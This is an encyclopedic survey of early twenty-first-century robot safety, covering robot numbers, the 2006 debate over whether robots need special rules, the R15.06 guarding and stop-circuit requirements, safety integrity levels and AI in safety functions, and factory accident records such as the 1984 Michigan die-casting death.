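# Safeguards against harm from robots in the early twenty-first century, and how commentators judged them

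## Which robots existed, and what was meant to keep people safe from them

Robot safety is the practice of preventing robots from injuring people and settling who pays when they do. It began in factories, where a fence usually separated the machines from the workers. Between about 2000 and 2015, robots also came into use in homes, hospitals and war zones and on public roads. Engineers, lawyers, philosophers and journalists then began to argue about whether the existing protections, most of them written for factory machinery, household appliances or conventional weapons, were adequate for these new uses. Here, a safeguard is any device, rule or legal consequence meant to prevent harm from a machine or to hold someone responsible for it.

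The word "robot" covered very different machines. CBS News' *U.N. Predicts Boom In Robot Labor*, a 2004 report on the United Nations' yearly robot count, used it for any machine that performs tasks automatically in a human-like way, often in place of a worker. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Navy, defined a robot more narrowly as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They defined autonomy as a machine's capacity, once switched on, to operate in the real world without outside control for extended periods and "at least in some areas of operation". The last condition makes autonomy a matter of degree, so a drone that navigates by itself while a remote pilot does the rest counts as a robot, but a remote-controlled toy car does not.

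An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and acts in them for some time without a person controlling each movement. Few of the period's famous robots fit that description well.

### The machines

The oldest and strongest were industrial robots, reprogrammable arms that usually stand in one place and weld, lift or assemble. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, estimated that 750,000 were at work in 2000, 923,000 in 2005, 1,059,000 in 2010 and 1,632,000 in 2015 (IFR 2016). Nobody counts the arms that factories scrap, so statisticians add up past sales and assume a working life. The total depends heavily on that assumption. UNECE's *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from the UN's economic commission for Europe, gives 848,000 robots at the end of 2004 if they last twelve years and 1,120,000 if they last fifteen.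 Robots were most concentrated in car plants, and in Germany and France the motor industry had more than one for every ten production workers.

A typical factory arm made almost no decisions and ran through a programmed series of movements even if somebody was standing in the way. Most of these arms were therefore not autonomous. They were dangerous because they were strong and could not detect people, so factories put fences around them. UNECE already expected better sensors and control systems to let people and robots interact, but in 2016 the IFR still listed the breakthrough of human-robot collaboration as a development for the next three years.

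Service robots work for people outside manufacturing. UNECE counted 25,000 in professional use at the end of 2004, including underwater vehicles (the largest group), milking machines, laboratory robots and demolition robots. It warned that the true number was probably much higher because many companies had supplied no data. Households were a much bigger market. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale at the end of 2001, and two years later about 610,000 robot vacuum cleaners and lawn-mowers were in use, according to UN News' *Robots are taking an increasing number of jobs, new UN report says* (2004). For a year later, UNECE put the number of domestic robots at 1.2 million. The best-known maker, the Massachusetts company iRobot, launched its disc-shaped Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and had sold more than 15 million home robots by the beginning of 2016, according to its annual report to investors,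 *Form 10-K* (2016).

The Roomba counts as autonomous, since its owner presses a button and leaves the room, but it had little to decide. iRobot explained that some of its machines navigate "simply by reacting to encounters with obstacles", for example by bumping into a chair leg and turning away. No Roomba used a camera to build and update a map of the home until September 2015.

Surgical robots, by contrast, were elaborate machines with hardly any independence. The da Vinci system, made by the Californian company Intuitive Surgical, has up to four arms that hold instruments and a camera inside the patient. The surgeon sits at a console nearby and moves a pair of controls, and the machine reproduces those movements at the instrument tips. It can scale them down, so that three millimetres of hand movement become one millimetre in the body, and it filters out tremor. Intuitive Surgical's *Form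 10-K* for 2015 reports 3,597 systems in hospitals worldwide and about 652,000 operations that year. The machine enforces a few rules itself. For example, a memory chip in each instrument blocks its use after a set number of procedures. Otherwise the surgeon makes the decisions, so by the test that Lin and colleagues proposed, the da Vinci is not very different from the toy car.

Driverless cars had to make the most decisions and were the rarest robots. In 2007 Boss, a robotic sport-utility vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, won the Urban Challenge, a $2 million race run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Google started its own project in 2009. When the project became public in October 2010, Popular Science's *Revealed* (2010) reported that seven test cars had each driven 1,000 miles without human intervention, and that the cars had driven some 140,000 miles in total with occasional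 intervention. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) counted eight cars, and its wording suggests that the 1,000 miles were the whole fleet's. Even if each of the seven cars drove 1,000 miles unaided, that was only about 5 percent of the total distance. A person always sat at the wheel, ready to take over, and a technician sat alongside to watch the software.

The early safety record is hard to interpret because it belonged to the car and its human minder together, and 140,000 miles is too short a distance to tell much about serious crashes. The only accident in those miles happened when another driver hit a Google car waiting at a red light. IEEE Spectrum's *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* took this, perhaps not entirely seriously, as "proving conclusively that robots are safer drivers than humans", which it did not. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience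 Than Any Human* (Korosec, 2016) reported that the fleet had covered 2 million miles in autonomous mode by October 2016, though it was still a test fleet.

The armed forces bought ground robots mainly to deal with roadside bombs. American troops had none when they invaded Iraq in 2003. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) counts 150 there by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Brookings' *Wired for War* gives about 12,000 as the overall American inventory, which fits the makers' own figures better. iRobot had sold only about 6,000 defence robots by the start of 2016, and its main competitor had close to 2,000 in the field in 2008. The same American inventory also included 5,331 unmanned aircraft.

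iRobot's bomb-disposal machine, the PackBot, normally worked by remote control, though it could drive itself back to where it had started. SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle carrying a machine gun, did even less unaided. It fired only when its operator, up to half a mile away, had identified a target on a video screen and pressed a button, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, which in January 2005 reported plans to send eighteen of them to the war within months. Three eventually went, and Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, found them stuck behind sandbags because senior officers did not trust them on combat missions. Lin and colleagues judged that most, if not all, military robots in use or in development were "semi-autonomous at best".

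Few robots were both independent and able to do great damage. The robots that moved about freely in large numbers were weak, and people controlled the armed ones. The self-driving car was the exception, so a person still supervised it.

### Hazard, risk, standards and law

In engineering, a hazard is anything that can hurt someone, such as a swinging arm, a blade or a hot surface. Risk combines how badly a hazard could hurt someone with how likely that is. Engineers assess a machine's risks by listing its hazards, rating the severity and likelihood of harm from each, and choosing protection to match. A welding arm is a severe hazard but may pose little risk behind a locked fence. A robot vacuum cleaner is a slight hazard, but millions are in use, often around small children and visitors who have never read the manual.

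Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its severity and likelihood. Lin and colleagues also asked whether the people exposed had consented, how much they knew when they consented, who they were, and who had the authority to decide for them. A factory worker has at least taken the job and can be trained for it, while a cyclist passing a test car has not agreed to any risk from it.

Written safety rules were either laws or consensus standards. Legislatures and government agencies made the laws, which bind everyone they cover and carry penalties. Committees of manufacturers, users and technical experts wrote the standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Even a voluntary standard can put pressure on a manufacturer, because customers may refuse to buy a machine that doesn't meet it, and a court may treat failure to follow it as a sign of carelessness.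 Most of the useful engineering detail for robots was in the standards, because statutes rarely specify things like how quickly an arm has to stop.

The safeguards also differ in when they act. A fence, a speed limit or a permit works before anyone is hurt, while compensation law works afterwards by moving the cost of an injury from the victim to someone else, often the manufacturer. The prospect of paying can also make a manufacturer more careful in advance. A rule made beforehand depends on someone foreseeing the accident, which is difficult with a new kind of machine, whereas a court can deal with an accident that nobody imagined. But compensation comes only after the injury, and the victim has to find a defendant who is legally responsible and able to pay.

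### The argument in 2006

The Economist covered these matters for general readers on 8 June 2006 in an article in its technology supplement, "Trust me, I'm a robot". Products already had to meet safety rules. The question was whether those rules were enough for a machine that moved around a house by itself, or whether robots needed their own.

Blay Whitby, an artificial-intelligence expert at the University of Sussex, was the gloomiest of the people the magazine interviewed. When it asked what anyone was doing to protect the public, he answered "Not enough". The Lifeboat Foundation's short biography, *Dr. Blay Whitby*, reproduces the passage. This did not surprise Whitby, because he reckoned that safety-critical computing, the design of computer systems whose failure can injure people, was barely a decade old. The article also listed people whom robots had crushed, hit on the head, welded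 or doused with molten aluminium, and cited a British count of 77 robot-related accidents in the previous year.

Hirochika Inoue, a Japanese roboticist, was calmer. He thought the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which The Economist had brought up, mostly restated common-sense principles that designers already applied to modern appliances. Colin Angle, the chief executive of iRobot, went further and told the magazine that existing regulation would deal with much of the problem. He was not yet persuaded that robots were different enough to deserve special treatment.

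The three men had different machines in mind. Angle was thinking of the Roomba, a light disc close to the floor, and his answer was reasonable for that machine. It was also convenient for his company. Two years earlier he had told CBS News that "Our biggest hurdle right now is skepticism", and a company trying to win over doubtful customers has little to gain from new robot regulations. His answer is harder to apply to the rest of iRobot's catalogue, which included the PackBot. The accidents in the article were plainly industrial. They are evidence that people were still getting hurt in places that had specialised robot safeguards, but weak evidence about whether a vacuum cleaner needs any.

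Inoue's comparison with appliances has a different weakness. A toaster stays on the counter, so its designer can foresee most of the ways it might burn someone. A mobile robot encounters hazards as it moves around, including stairs, pets and sleeping people, and its designer cannot list them all. Appliance rules could cover the robot's battery and sharp edges, but they offered less guidance on how it should behave.

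Proposals for rules about robots' behaviour were already circulating. A fortnight before the article, the security writer Bruce Schneier had put one up for discussion in *A Robotic Bill of Rights* (Schneier, 2006). The first reader to comment predicted that a robot would probably come with a software licence, so the buyer would be a licensee and not its owner. Any rule that gave the owner authority over the robot might then give that authority to a large technology company.

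In *Ethical robots?*, a blog post from the same month, the philosopher Luciano Floridi recommended the Economist's coverage but wrote that it contained no ethics as a philosopher would understand the term. Nearly all of it concerned safety, legal responsibility and sex. Floridi thought it had missed the interesting problem even on sex, because it covered whether the law should allow sex robots that look like children, but not whether synthetic pornography is wrong at all when the user is the only real person involved. He did accept that the topics were important, and that a magazine article was a good way to make people see that computing raises moral questions.

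This accurately described the 2006 debate, and it holds for much of what came later. Most of the available safeguards dealt with bodily injury and who should pay for it. Few could address whether a machine should be doing a particular job at all, a question that became pressing mainly for machines used to kill.

### The safeguards on offer

Seven kinds of safeguard were in use or under discussion in these years:

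- Fences, interlocks and stop circuits kept people out of a factory robot's reach, or halted the robot when someone opened a gate or pressed a button.
- Limits on force and speed allowed a robot to work beside a person without a fence, by keeping any collision too gentle to injure.
- Inspection, approval and permits let a public authority examine a machine, or set conditions on it, before or during its use.
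- Product liability made manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products caused.
- Asimov's Three Laws were fiction, but Ladkin (2009), in *Securing the Interface*, recalled that forty years earlier they were what there was for anyone wanting principles of safe robot behaviour.
- Codes of conduct asked the people who built and deployed robots to accept duties that the law did not yet impose.
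- The laws of war, together with the armed forces' own policies, restricted what an armed robot could attack and which decisions a person had to make.

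## Fences, interlocks and stop circuits around factory robots

The Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999), which engineers call R15.06, was the detailed American rulebook for keeping people away from running robot arms. The committee that approved it included robot manufacturers, car companies, the car workers' union, an insurer and government laboratories. It was a voluntary consensus standard, but regulators decided how far employers had to follow it. Fryman (2005), in *ANSI/RIA Remains Widely Accepted Standard for Safety*, counted more than 12,000 copies in distribution and reported that a five-year review had left the text unchanged. Fryman was the association's own director of standards, and the number of copies does not show how many factories complied.

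The standard covers automatically controlled, reprogrammable arms with at least three axes of movement. It sets separate duties for the robot's manufacturer, the integrator who combines it with tools, conveyors and fences into a working cell, and the user, meaning the employer. Clause 1.4 excludes, among other machines, undersea and space robots, remotely operated manipulators, prosthetics and other aids for disabled people, micro-robots that move less than a millimetre, autonomous mobile robots, and robots for surgery and service. The standard therefore did not cover the Roomba, the da Vinci, the PackBot or Google's cars.

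### Fences and gates

An arm's work envelope is usually larger than the space its job requires. The installer can reduce it with limiting devices, such as steel blocks in the path of a joint, which must be able to stop the arm at full speed and full load. The fence has to stand outside the remaining area, called the "restricted space". If the fence enclosed only the robot's programmed movements, a programming mistake could send the arm through it.

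A fixed barrier can be removed only with tools. Its lower edge can be at most 0.3 metres above the floor and its top must be at least 1.5 metres above the floor, unless other devices cover the gap. Any openings must be small enough for their distance from the hazard. A slot up to 6 millimetres wide can be as close as 13 millimetres to the moving parts, while one between 49 and 132 millimetres wide, which a whole arm could fit through, must be at least 915 millimetres away. The committee based these figures on research at the insurer Liberty Mutual. Fences around robots that carry parts may also need to be taller, in case a gripper releases a part while the robot is swinging it.

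People have to get in to clear jams and change tools, so most fences have a gate with an interlock. OSHA's *Guidelines for Robotics Safety* (1987), from the American workplace safety agency, describes the usual arrangement, in which opening any gate stops the robot and the machinery around it. To restart them, somebody must close the gate and then operate a switch outside the fence. Under R15.06, the gate must also open outwards or sideways and must not close by itself. If a whole person can fit inside the fence, the gate must unlock easily from within, even during a power cut.

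The switch on the gate can fail too. In a poor design, a spring separates the electrical contacts when the gate opens, so the robot can keep running if the spring breaks or the contacts weld together. R15.06 recommends a "positive opening" switch, in which the gate's movement forces the contacts apart. Another arrangement uses trapped keys. Turning off the main circuit breaker frees a key that fits the gate lock, and the lock then releases a second key. The worker carries the second key into the cell, and nobody can restore the power until it is returned.

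### Sensors and emergency stops

Where workers constantly load parts, a fence is awkward, so the installer can use a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when something interrupts a beam, or a pressure mat on the floor. The mat has to detect 30 kilograms on a disc 80 millimetres across and respond in less than a tenth of a second, because a person might otherwise step lightly across it without triggering a stop. Area scanners sweep a beam over the floor and detect reflections. R15.06 warns that some may miss dark clothing, and that a scanner that cannot detect objects as small as 70 millimetres may miss an ankle. In 1987 OSHA still advised against laser and ultrasonic detectors unless a specific analysis supported them.

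These devices do not have to recognise a person. A light curtain responds in the same way to a hand, a broom or a cardboard box, which causes some unnecessary stops but makes it fairly easy to test. It does not respond during muting, when the control system briefly switches it off to let a workpiece pass. R15.06 allows muting only when people are not exposed to the hazard and cannot reach it without triggering a stop. The committee specifically exempted the sensors from having to detect somebody "riding inside a car body".

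Emergency stops are for hazards that a person notices. Every operator's station and every hand-held control that can move the robot needs one. The button is red on a yellow background, has no cover, and is large enough to hit with a palm. Pressing it overrides all other controls and removes power from the motors. Someone then has to reset it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the robot.

Gates and sensors use a separate "safety stop" circuit, which also removes motor power but keeps the robot's place in its program, so an ordinary interruption disrupts production less. Both kinds of stop have to do more than cut the power. OSHA pointed out that sudden loss of power could drop the arm or fling a workpiece, and recommended brakes that counteract the arm's momentum.

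### Programming inside the fence

A fence cannot protect people who have to work inside it, near the arm, while the robot's motors have power. A programmer teaching a robot its task, for example, usually stands beside it and uses a hand-held control called a pendant to move the arm from point to point while the controller records the positions.

R15.06 requires new pendants to have a three-position enabling device. The arm can move only while the programmer holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing too hard, because tests had shown that people in an emergency may either release an object or grip it harder. While the pendant is in use, no other control can start the robot. Anyone else in the restricted space needs their own enabling device or additional clearance and guarding.

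The arm must also move no faster than 250 millimetres (10 inches) per second, measured at the tool centre point, which is roughly the working tip of the tool. This gives people time to step away or stop the robot. R15.06 also requires 0.45 metres of clearance between the arm's movements and any wall, pillar or machine that could trap someone, or else extra devices to stop the robot there. At the speed limit, the tip takes 1.8 seconds to cross that gap. Trapping was a known danger. A die-casting worker died in 1984 after a robot pinned him against a steel pole.

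The speed limit has weaknesses. When the tool follows a straight line, other parts of the arm can move faster than its tip, and R15.06 tells the programmer to be careful. A slow arm can still crush someone, because limiting speed does not limit force. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the international counterpart to R15.06, made the acceptable speed depend partly on the forces involved and recommended a maximum of 250 millimetres per second. R15.06 cites no experiment for this figure, though it cites research for the size of fence openings and mentions tests for the enabling device.

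Some faults appear only at full speed, so the standard allows one person inside for a high-speed check of the program. The first cycle must be slow, and the person then raises the speed in steps while standing clear of the arm's path. The 1999 edition banned the earlier practice of attended continuous operation, and it also forbids using the high-speed check for regular production.

### Choosing the protection

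To follow R15.06, an employer could install a prescribed set of guards, with the most dependable type of stop circuit throughout. Alternatively, the employer could carry out a risk assessment, which could justify simpler protection where the risk was lower.

The assessment begins with a list of every task people perform on the robot, including cleaning and repairs, and the hazards of each. The annex suggests that a group of four to eight people do this, including operators and maintenance workers. They imagine the cell without any safeguards and answer three questions about each hazard:

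- Severity is serious (S2) if the injury could be fatal, is normally irreversible or needs more than first aid. Otherwise it is slight (S1).
- Exposure is frequent (E2) if it typically happens more than once an hour, and infrequent (E1) if it happens less than once a day or shift.
- Avoidance is unlikely (A2) if the person cannot get out of the way or the robot moves faster than 250 millimetres per second. It is likely (A1) if the person has enough warning or the robot is slower.

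The answers determine a category, which sets the minimum protection and the quality of the circuit behind it. The four circuit types are explained below.

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Category | Minimum protection | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Frequent | Unlikely | R1 | Eliminate the hazard or substitute a lesser one | Control reliable |
| Serious | Frequent | Likely | R2A | Prevent access or stop the hazard | Control reliable |
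| Serious | Infrequent | Either | R2B | Prevent access or stop the hazard | Single channel with monitoring |
| Slight | Frequent | Unlikely | R2C | Prevent access or stop the hazard | Single channel |
| Slight | Frequent | Likely | R3A | Barriers without interlocks, clearance, procedures | Single channel |
| Slight | Infrequent | Unlikely | R3B | Barriers without interlocks, clearance, procedures | Simple |
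| Slight | Infrequent | Likely | R4 | Warnings and training | Simple |

The annex gives the example of changing the tip on a welding robot. The moving arm could strike the worker, a hazard rated as serious, frequent and unlikely to be avoidable, which puts it in category R1. Ideally the employer would eliminate the hazard, perhaps by automating the tip change. If that is impossible, R1 requires the guards in category R2 as well as the procedures, warnings and training in the lower categories. The guard used in the example is an interlocked gate that cuts power to the robot's motors.

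The group then repeats the assessment with the gate in place. A blow from the arm would still be serious, but people are now exposed to the hazard infrequently and are likely to be able to avoid it. A separate table for hazards that already have safeguards puts this combination in R3B, and the group can stop assessing the hazard once it reaches R3 or R4. The remaining risk is supposed to be one that people would normally accept, such as the risk of driving a car.

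This procedure makes people think about maintenance as well as production, but the ratings depend heavily on judgement. For example, a task that someone performs every three hours fits neither definition of exposure. Even the sample form is inconsistent. For cable repairs, it rates the danger to the eyes from chemicals in the water as slight before anyone shuts off and depressurises the water, and serious afterwards. The form is marked as only an example, but the slip shows how easily neat categories can hide a mistake. The low rating in the second assessment also depends on workers continuing to use the gate, so it no longer holds if somebody defeats the interlock.

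### How far away a guard must be

A light curtain is useless if a worker can reach through it and touch the arm before the arm stops. Clause 10.4.3 therefore gives a formula for the minimum distance between the device and the hazard:

D = K × (Ts + Tc + Tr) + Dpf

Ts is the longest time the machine takes to stop, Tc is the longest time its control system takes, and Tr is the response time of the safety device. Multiplying their sum by K, the person's approach speed, gives the distance the person can cover before the robot stops. Dpf allows for how far a hand or body can get past the device before the device detects it.

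The standard sets K at a minimum of 1.6 metres per second, the speed of a reaching hand and arm while the body stays still. The committee noted that a higher value may be needed if the person is also moving.

Suppose the three times add up to 0.5 seconds. The basic distance is then 1.6 × 0.5, or 0.8 metres. An interlocked gate has no depth allowance, so 0.8 metres is enough. The installer may subtract a little for the time the gate takes to open, if somebody has measured that time.

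For an upright light curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, the annex allows for how far fingers can slip between the beams. It subtracts about 7 millimetres from the detectable width and multiplies the result by 3.4, giving an allowance of roughly 80 millimetres, so the curtain must be about 0.88 metres from the hazard. Widely spaced beams let a whole arm through before they react, so their allowance is at least 0.9 metres, which brings the total to 1.7 metres. A horizontal sensing field near the floor has an allowance of 1.2 metres, for a total of 2 metres, because a person standing at its edge can lean over it.

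A faster stop saves floor space. If the robot in this example stopped in 0.25 seconds, the light curtain could be about 0.48 metres away. The manufacturer has to publish stopping times for the three axes with the greatest movement, measured at full speed, full reach and maximum load. The employer can then check the installation with a timer and a tape measure. However, the calculated distance is adequate only if the assumptions about the person are correct. For someone approaching at 2.5 metres per second, the original half-second stop would need 1.25 metres, plus any depth allowance.

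### Making the stop dependable

Even a correctly placed light curtain will fail if its signal does not stop the motors. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), an online version of a text from the 1990s, cites Japanese investigations that attributed more than half of robot accidents to faults in electronic control circuits and less than 20 percent to human error. It gives no case numbers, so these shares deserve some caution. Training cannot prevent accidents caused by control system faults. Clause 4.5 of R15.06 addresses such faults by defining four levels of circuit.

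A simple circuit has one path from the sensor to the motor power, which may run through an ordinary programmable controller. A single-channel circuit also has one path, but it uses proven designs and should use components that have passed safety tests. If a relay in either circuit sticks, the robot may not stop, and nobody may notice the fault until they need the robot to stop. A single-channel circuit with monitoring adds a check when the machine starts and periodically afterwards, but a fault can still disable the stop between checks.

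"Control reliable" means that the failure of any single component cannot prevent the robot from stopping. Engineers can achieve this with two relays, each able to cut the power by itself, and a monitor that compares them. If one relay's contacts weld together, the other still stops the arm, and the monitor detects the disagreement and prevents a restart until somebody repairs the fault. A single event, such as a power surge, can still damage both relays, so designers have to consider such shared causes when they are reasonably likely.

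IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard on electronic safety systems, defined four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate (IEC, 1997). R15.06 sets no such target for control-reliable circuits. For a safety function that operates continuously or more than about once a year, such as a gate interlock, the IEC target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect people.

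| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

These periods are averages for equipment that runs day and night, and they are less reassuring for a large company. If it had 1,000 robot cells, each with a gate interlock that failed at the highest rate SIL 2 allows, it would have about nine dangerous failures a year. Most might injure nobody, because a failed interlock can injure someone only if they rely on it before the fault is found.

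A failure rate also covers only one safety function. A SIL 3 interlock will reliably stop the robot when the gate opens, but it does not protect a worker who is still inside when a colleague closes the gate and restarts the machine. R15.06 therefore separately requires whoever restarts the cell to have a clear view of it or another way, preferably automatic, to check whether anyone is inside.

### Software and artificial intelligence

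Safety circuits were originally mostly relays and wires, and the committee was cautious about replacing them with software. Clause 6.4 allows a software-based controller if it is as safe as a control-reliable hardwired circuit. Any single failure of a safety component or its built-in software must shut the system down safely and prevent automatic operation until somebody corrects the fault. An accredited American testing laboratory must also certify the controller.

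Duplicating a computer is less helpful than duplicating a relay. Relays wear out at different times, but a programming error is in every copy from the start, so two identical computers will make the same mistake at the same time. R15.06 suggests using different microprocessors and self-checking. The ILO text recommends having separate teams develop the systems.

Software doesn't wear out, so engineers can't work out its failure rate from wear. In the software part of its standard, IEC (1997) therefore rated programming and testing methods for each safety integrity level (SIL). It highly recommended coding rules at every level. It made no recommendation on mathematical proof of a program's correctness at SIL 1, but recommended it at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommended it at SIL 4. At the higher levels, it also highly recommended limiting techniques that make software harder to analyse, such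 as routines that call themselves. These recommendations were generally meant to produce programs whose behaviour engineers could predict.

The 1997 text's entry on artificial intelligence covers only "fault correction", meaning AI that helps a system respond to its own faults. It makes no recommendation for or against this use at SIL 1 and marks it "NR", not recommended, at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers could still use such a method if they justified it to the safety assessor. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by a chip manufacturer, gives the same ratings for the 2010 edition but treats them as guidance on AI in general.

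Neither standard prevented a factory from using AI to plan an arm's ordinary movements. A fence around the robot, with a conventional interlock on the gate, would protect people outside it even if the AI chose a strange path. The difficulty arose when the AI was part of the safety function, for example if a camera system had to recognise a person before the robot would stop.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It gives developers information and options, not binding requirements.

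The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an unchanged national edition of the report, explains why machine learning is hard to verify. Engineers normally test a program against a specification, but a learned function may not have one. Both its training data and its tests may omit rare and dangerous situations. If the system keeps learning after testing, its behaviour can gradually drift from what the engineers tested.

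The report sorts AI technologies by how far they can meet existing safety standards, and their uses by how much they affect the final system. Where a technology cannot meet the standards directly, the report suggests other ways to build a case for safety, such as a separate supervisor that keeps the system within fixed limits, or a mechanism that detects trouble and switches control away from the AI. Both resemble the factory arrangement, in which a simpler device can override a complicated one. The main change since 1997 is that developers now have a method for considering AI in safety functions, whereas the older standard mostly advised against it.

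The work is unfinished. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes planned guidance on the same subjects in a new technical specification, TS 22440. A further part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. Railway engineers remain cautious too, and *Railway Applications*, a 2026 draft amendment to their software standard, would acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not critical to safety.

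### The limits of separation

ISO's two basic principles of accident prevention were to keep people out of the guarded space during automatic operation and to remove or reduce hazards when people had to go inside. Keeping people out was a sound approach for ordinary production. A fence works regardless of what the robot's program does, and an inspector can see whether it is there. It also allows the robot to be fast and strong, which is often why the factory bought it.

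Separation worked less well for the people who programmed and maintained the robots. OSHA reported in 1987 that studies in Sweden and Japan had found many accidents during programming, adjustment, testing, cleaning and repair. According to the ILO text, most robot accidents also happened outside normal operation. These findings are consistent with fences protecting people during production, but they do not show how effective the fences were, because neither source compares the hours people spent on each kind of work.

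Guards also give workers a reason to bypass them. If every small jam requires a full stop and restart, a spare gate key becomes useful. The R15.06 committee told employers to design cells so that workers had no motivation to bypass the safeguards, and to check the design for faults if people kept asking for spare keys. This was sensible advice, but it shows that the safeguards depended on management as well as equipment.

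Outside the factory, the first difficulty was that many robots moved around, so there was no fixed area to enclose. A hospital delivery robot that kept the 0.88-metre margin from the earlier example would stop almost every time someone passed it in a corridor, and the margin would have to be larger still to allow for the robot's own movement. Other robots, such as surgical robots and machines that lift patients out of bed, could not be fenced off because they had to touch people to do their work.

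Factory safeguards also assumed that stopping was safe. This is usually true of a welding arm with good brakes, but not of a car in the fast lane of a motorway or an aircraft in flight. A surgical robot that freezes with its instruments inside a patient creates a new problem for the surgeon. These machines need a way to continue safely after a fault, or at least to reach a place where they can stop.

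R15.06 also relied on an employer to train workers, control the keys and maintain the guards. Nobody has these duties in a private home, and nobody can train the pedestrians on a public road.

Removing the fence also made the safety function harder to build. In a factory, a sensor could stop the robot whenever anything crossed a line. A driverless car that braked for every plastic bag would be unusable and might cause collisions, so it has to distinguish a bag from a child and predict where the child will go. This requires complex software, often with machine learning, in the part of the system where predictable programs mattered most under IEC 61508.

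## What injury records showed about factory safeguards

Factories had fenced in their robots for decades before other robots were used in homes and on roads, so factory records ought to contain the best evidence on whether safeguards work. That evidence comes from accident investigations, which can explain how a safeguard failed in one place, and from injury counts. The counts cover many more accidents but usually leave out how many robots there were and how long people worked near them.

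### A death at a die-casting plant

In July 1984 a robot at a Michigan die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a steel pole, and he died five days later. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, published the findings of NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. The operator had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had finished the robot manufacturer's week-long training course three weeks before the accident.

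The robot took castings out of a die-casting machine, dipped them in a cooling tank and put them into a trimming press. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood on two sides of it. The rail left a 32-inch (81-centimetre) gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch (48-centimetre) gap at its other end, beside the press. Anyone could walk in through either gap without opening the gate, so the interlock would not stop the robot.

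Nobody saw the operator enter the robot's work area. He had an air hose with him, and his co-workers thought he might have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a pole 4 inches (10 centimetres) thick, which the company had installed as a safeguard to stop the arm if it moved erratically. The robot stalled against his chest but kept pressing because it had not completed its programmed movement. The worker at the next machine, who could not see the robot from there, came to look after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Co-workers tried and failed to free the operator with the robot's hand-held control, and the director of manufacturing then freed him with a control from another robot.

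The interlock covered the gate but not the gaps beside it, and the "safety pole" created the pinch point that killed the man. The robot also stayed powered when it stalled. Sanderson and colleagues suggested software that would reverse the arm when it met an obstruction. One American manufacturer had already developed such software.

The company afterwards put up a chain-link fence that covered the gaps. NIOSH's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* stated that this made unauthorised entry "impossible", but Sanderson and colleagues later wrote that the fence made entry "more difficult". The later wording was more accurate, because a fence had already failed to keep a worker out in Japan. The Economist's *Trust me, I'm a robot* (2006) reports that Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old factory worker, climbed over a safety fence at a Kawasaki plant in 1981 to do maintenance on a robot. In his haste he did not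 switch it off properly, and its hydraulic arm pushed him into a grinding machine.

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan case with four Japanese deaths, one of them apparently Urada's, and found five common features:

- The victims had experience with robots and training in robot safety.
- They went into the work envelope to fix a problem themselves.
- They broke a safety rule or bypassed a safeguard, deliberately or by accident.
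- The robot struck them from behind.
- It pushed or crushed them against another piece of equipment.

They called the similarities "striking" but admitted that five cases were very few. One of the Japanese deaths also fits the list poorly. A worker started a welding robot while an unsuspecting colleague was still within its reach, and the short description includes no rule that the victim broke. It is also unsurprising that the victims were experienced, since experienced workers probably spent the most time near robots.

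### Early surveys in Sweden and Japan

Researchers in Sweden and Japan began counting robot accidents in the 1970s. Jones (1986) brought the main surveys together in *A Study of Safety and Production Problems and Safety Strategies*, a doctoral thesis at Imperial College London.

| Survey | Period | Accidents | Number of robots, or rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish metalworkers' union, 21 branches | 1976 to mid-1978 | 15 | About 2.5 accidents a year per 100 robots |
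| Swedish study of control-system accidents | 1979 to 1981 | 29 | About 1 a year per 100 robots, with cases missing |
| Swedish occupational safety board | 1979 to 1983 | 36 | Not given |
| Japanese industrial safety institute | Published in 1977 | 18 | Not given |
| Japanese Labour Ministry, 190 plants | 1978 to mid-1982 | 11, two of them fatal | About 4,340 robots at the end |

The union's rate matches the one accident per 40 robots that Sanderson and colleagues quote for Sweden in 1977. It is based on seven accidents a year. The later Swedish rate is lower, but the researchers who produced it admitted it was a substantial underestimate, so it does not show that safeguards had improved.

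Of the 36 Swedish injuries, 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up. In the table that Jones reproduces, another 14 happened during adjustments in the course of operation, meaning that somebody reached in to correct something while the robot was running. Sanderson and colleagues list these 14 under "normal operation", which could be misread as meaning that guards failed during ordinary production. According to the Swedish analyst, the most common cause of injury was adjusting material by hand close to an arm with no screen or guard. Many of these accidents are therefore little evidence of how well guards worked, because no guard was there.

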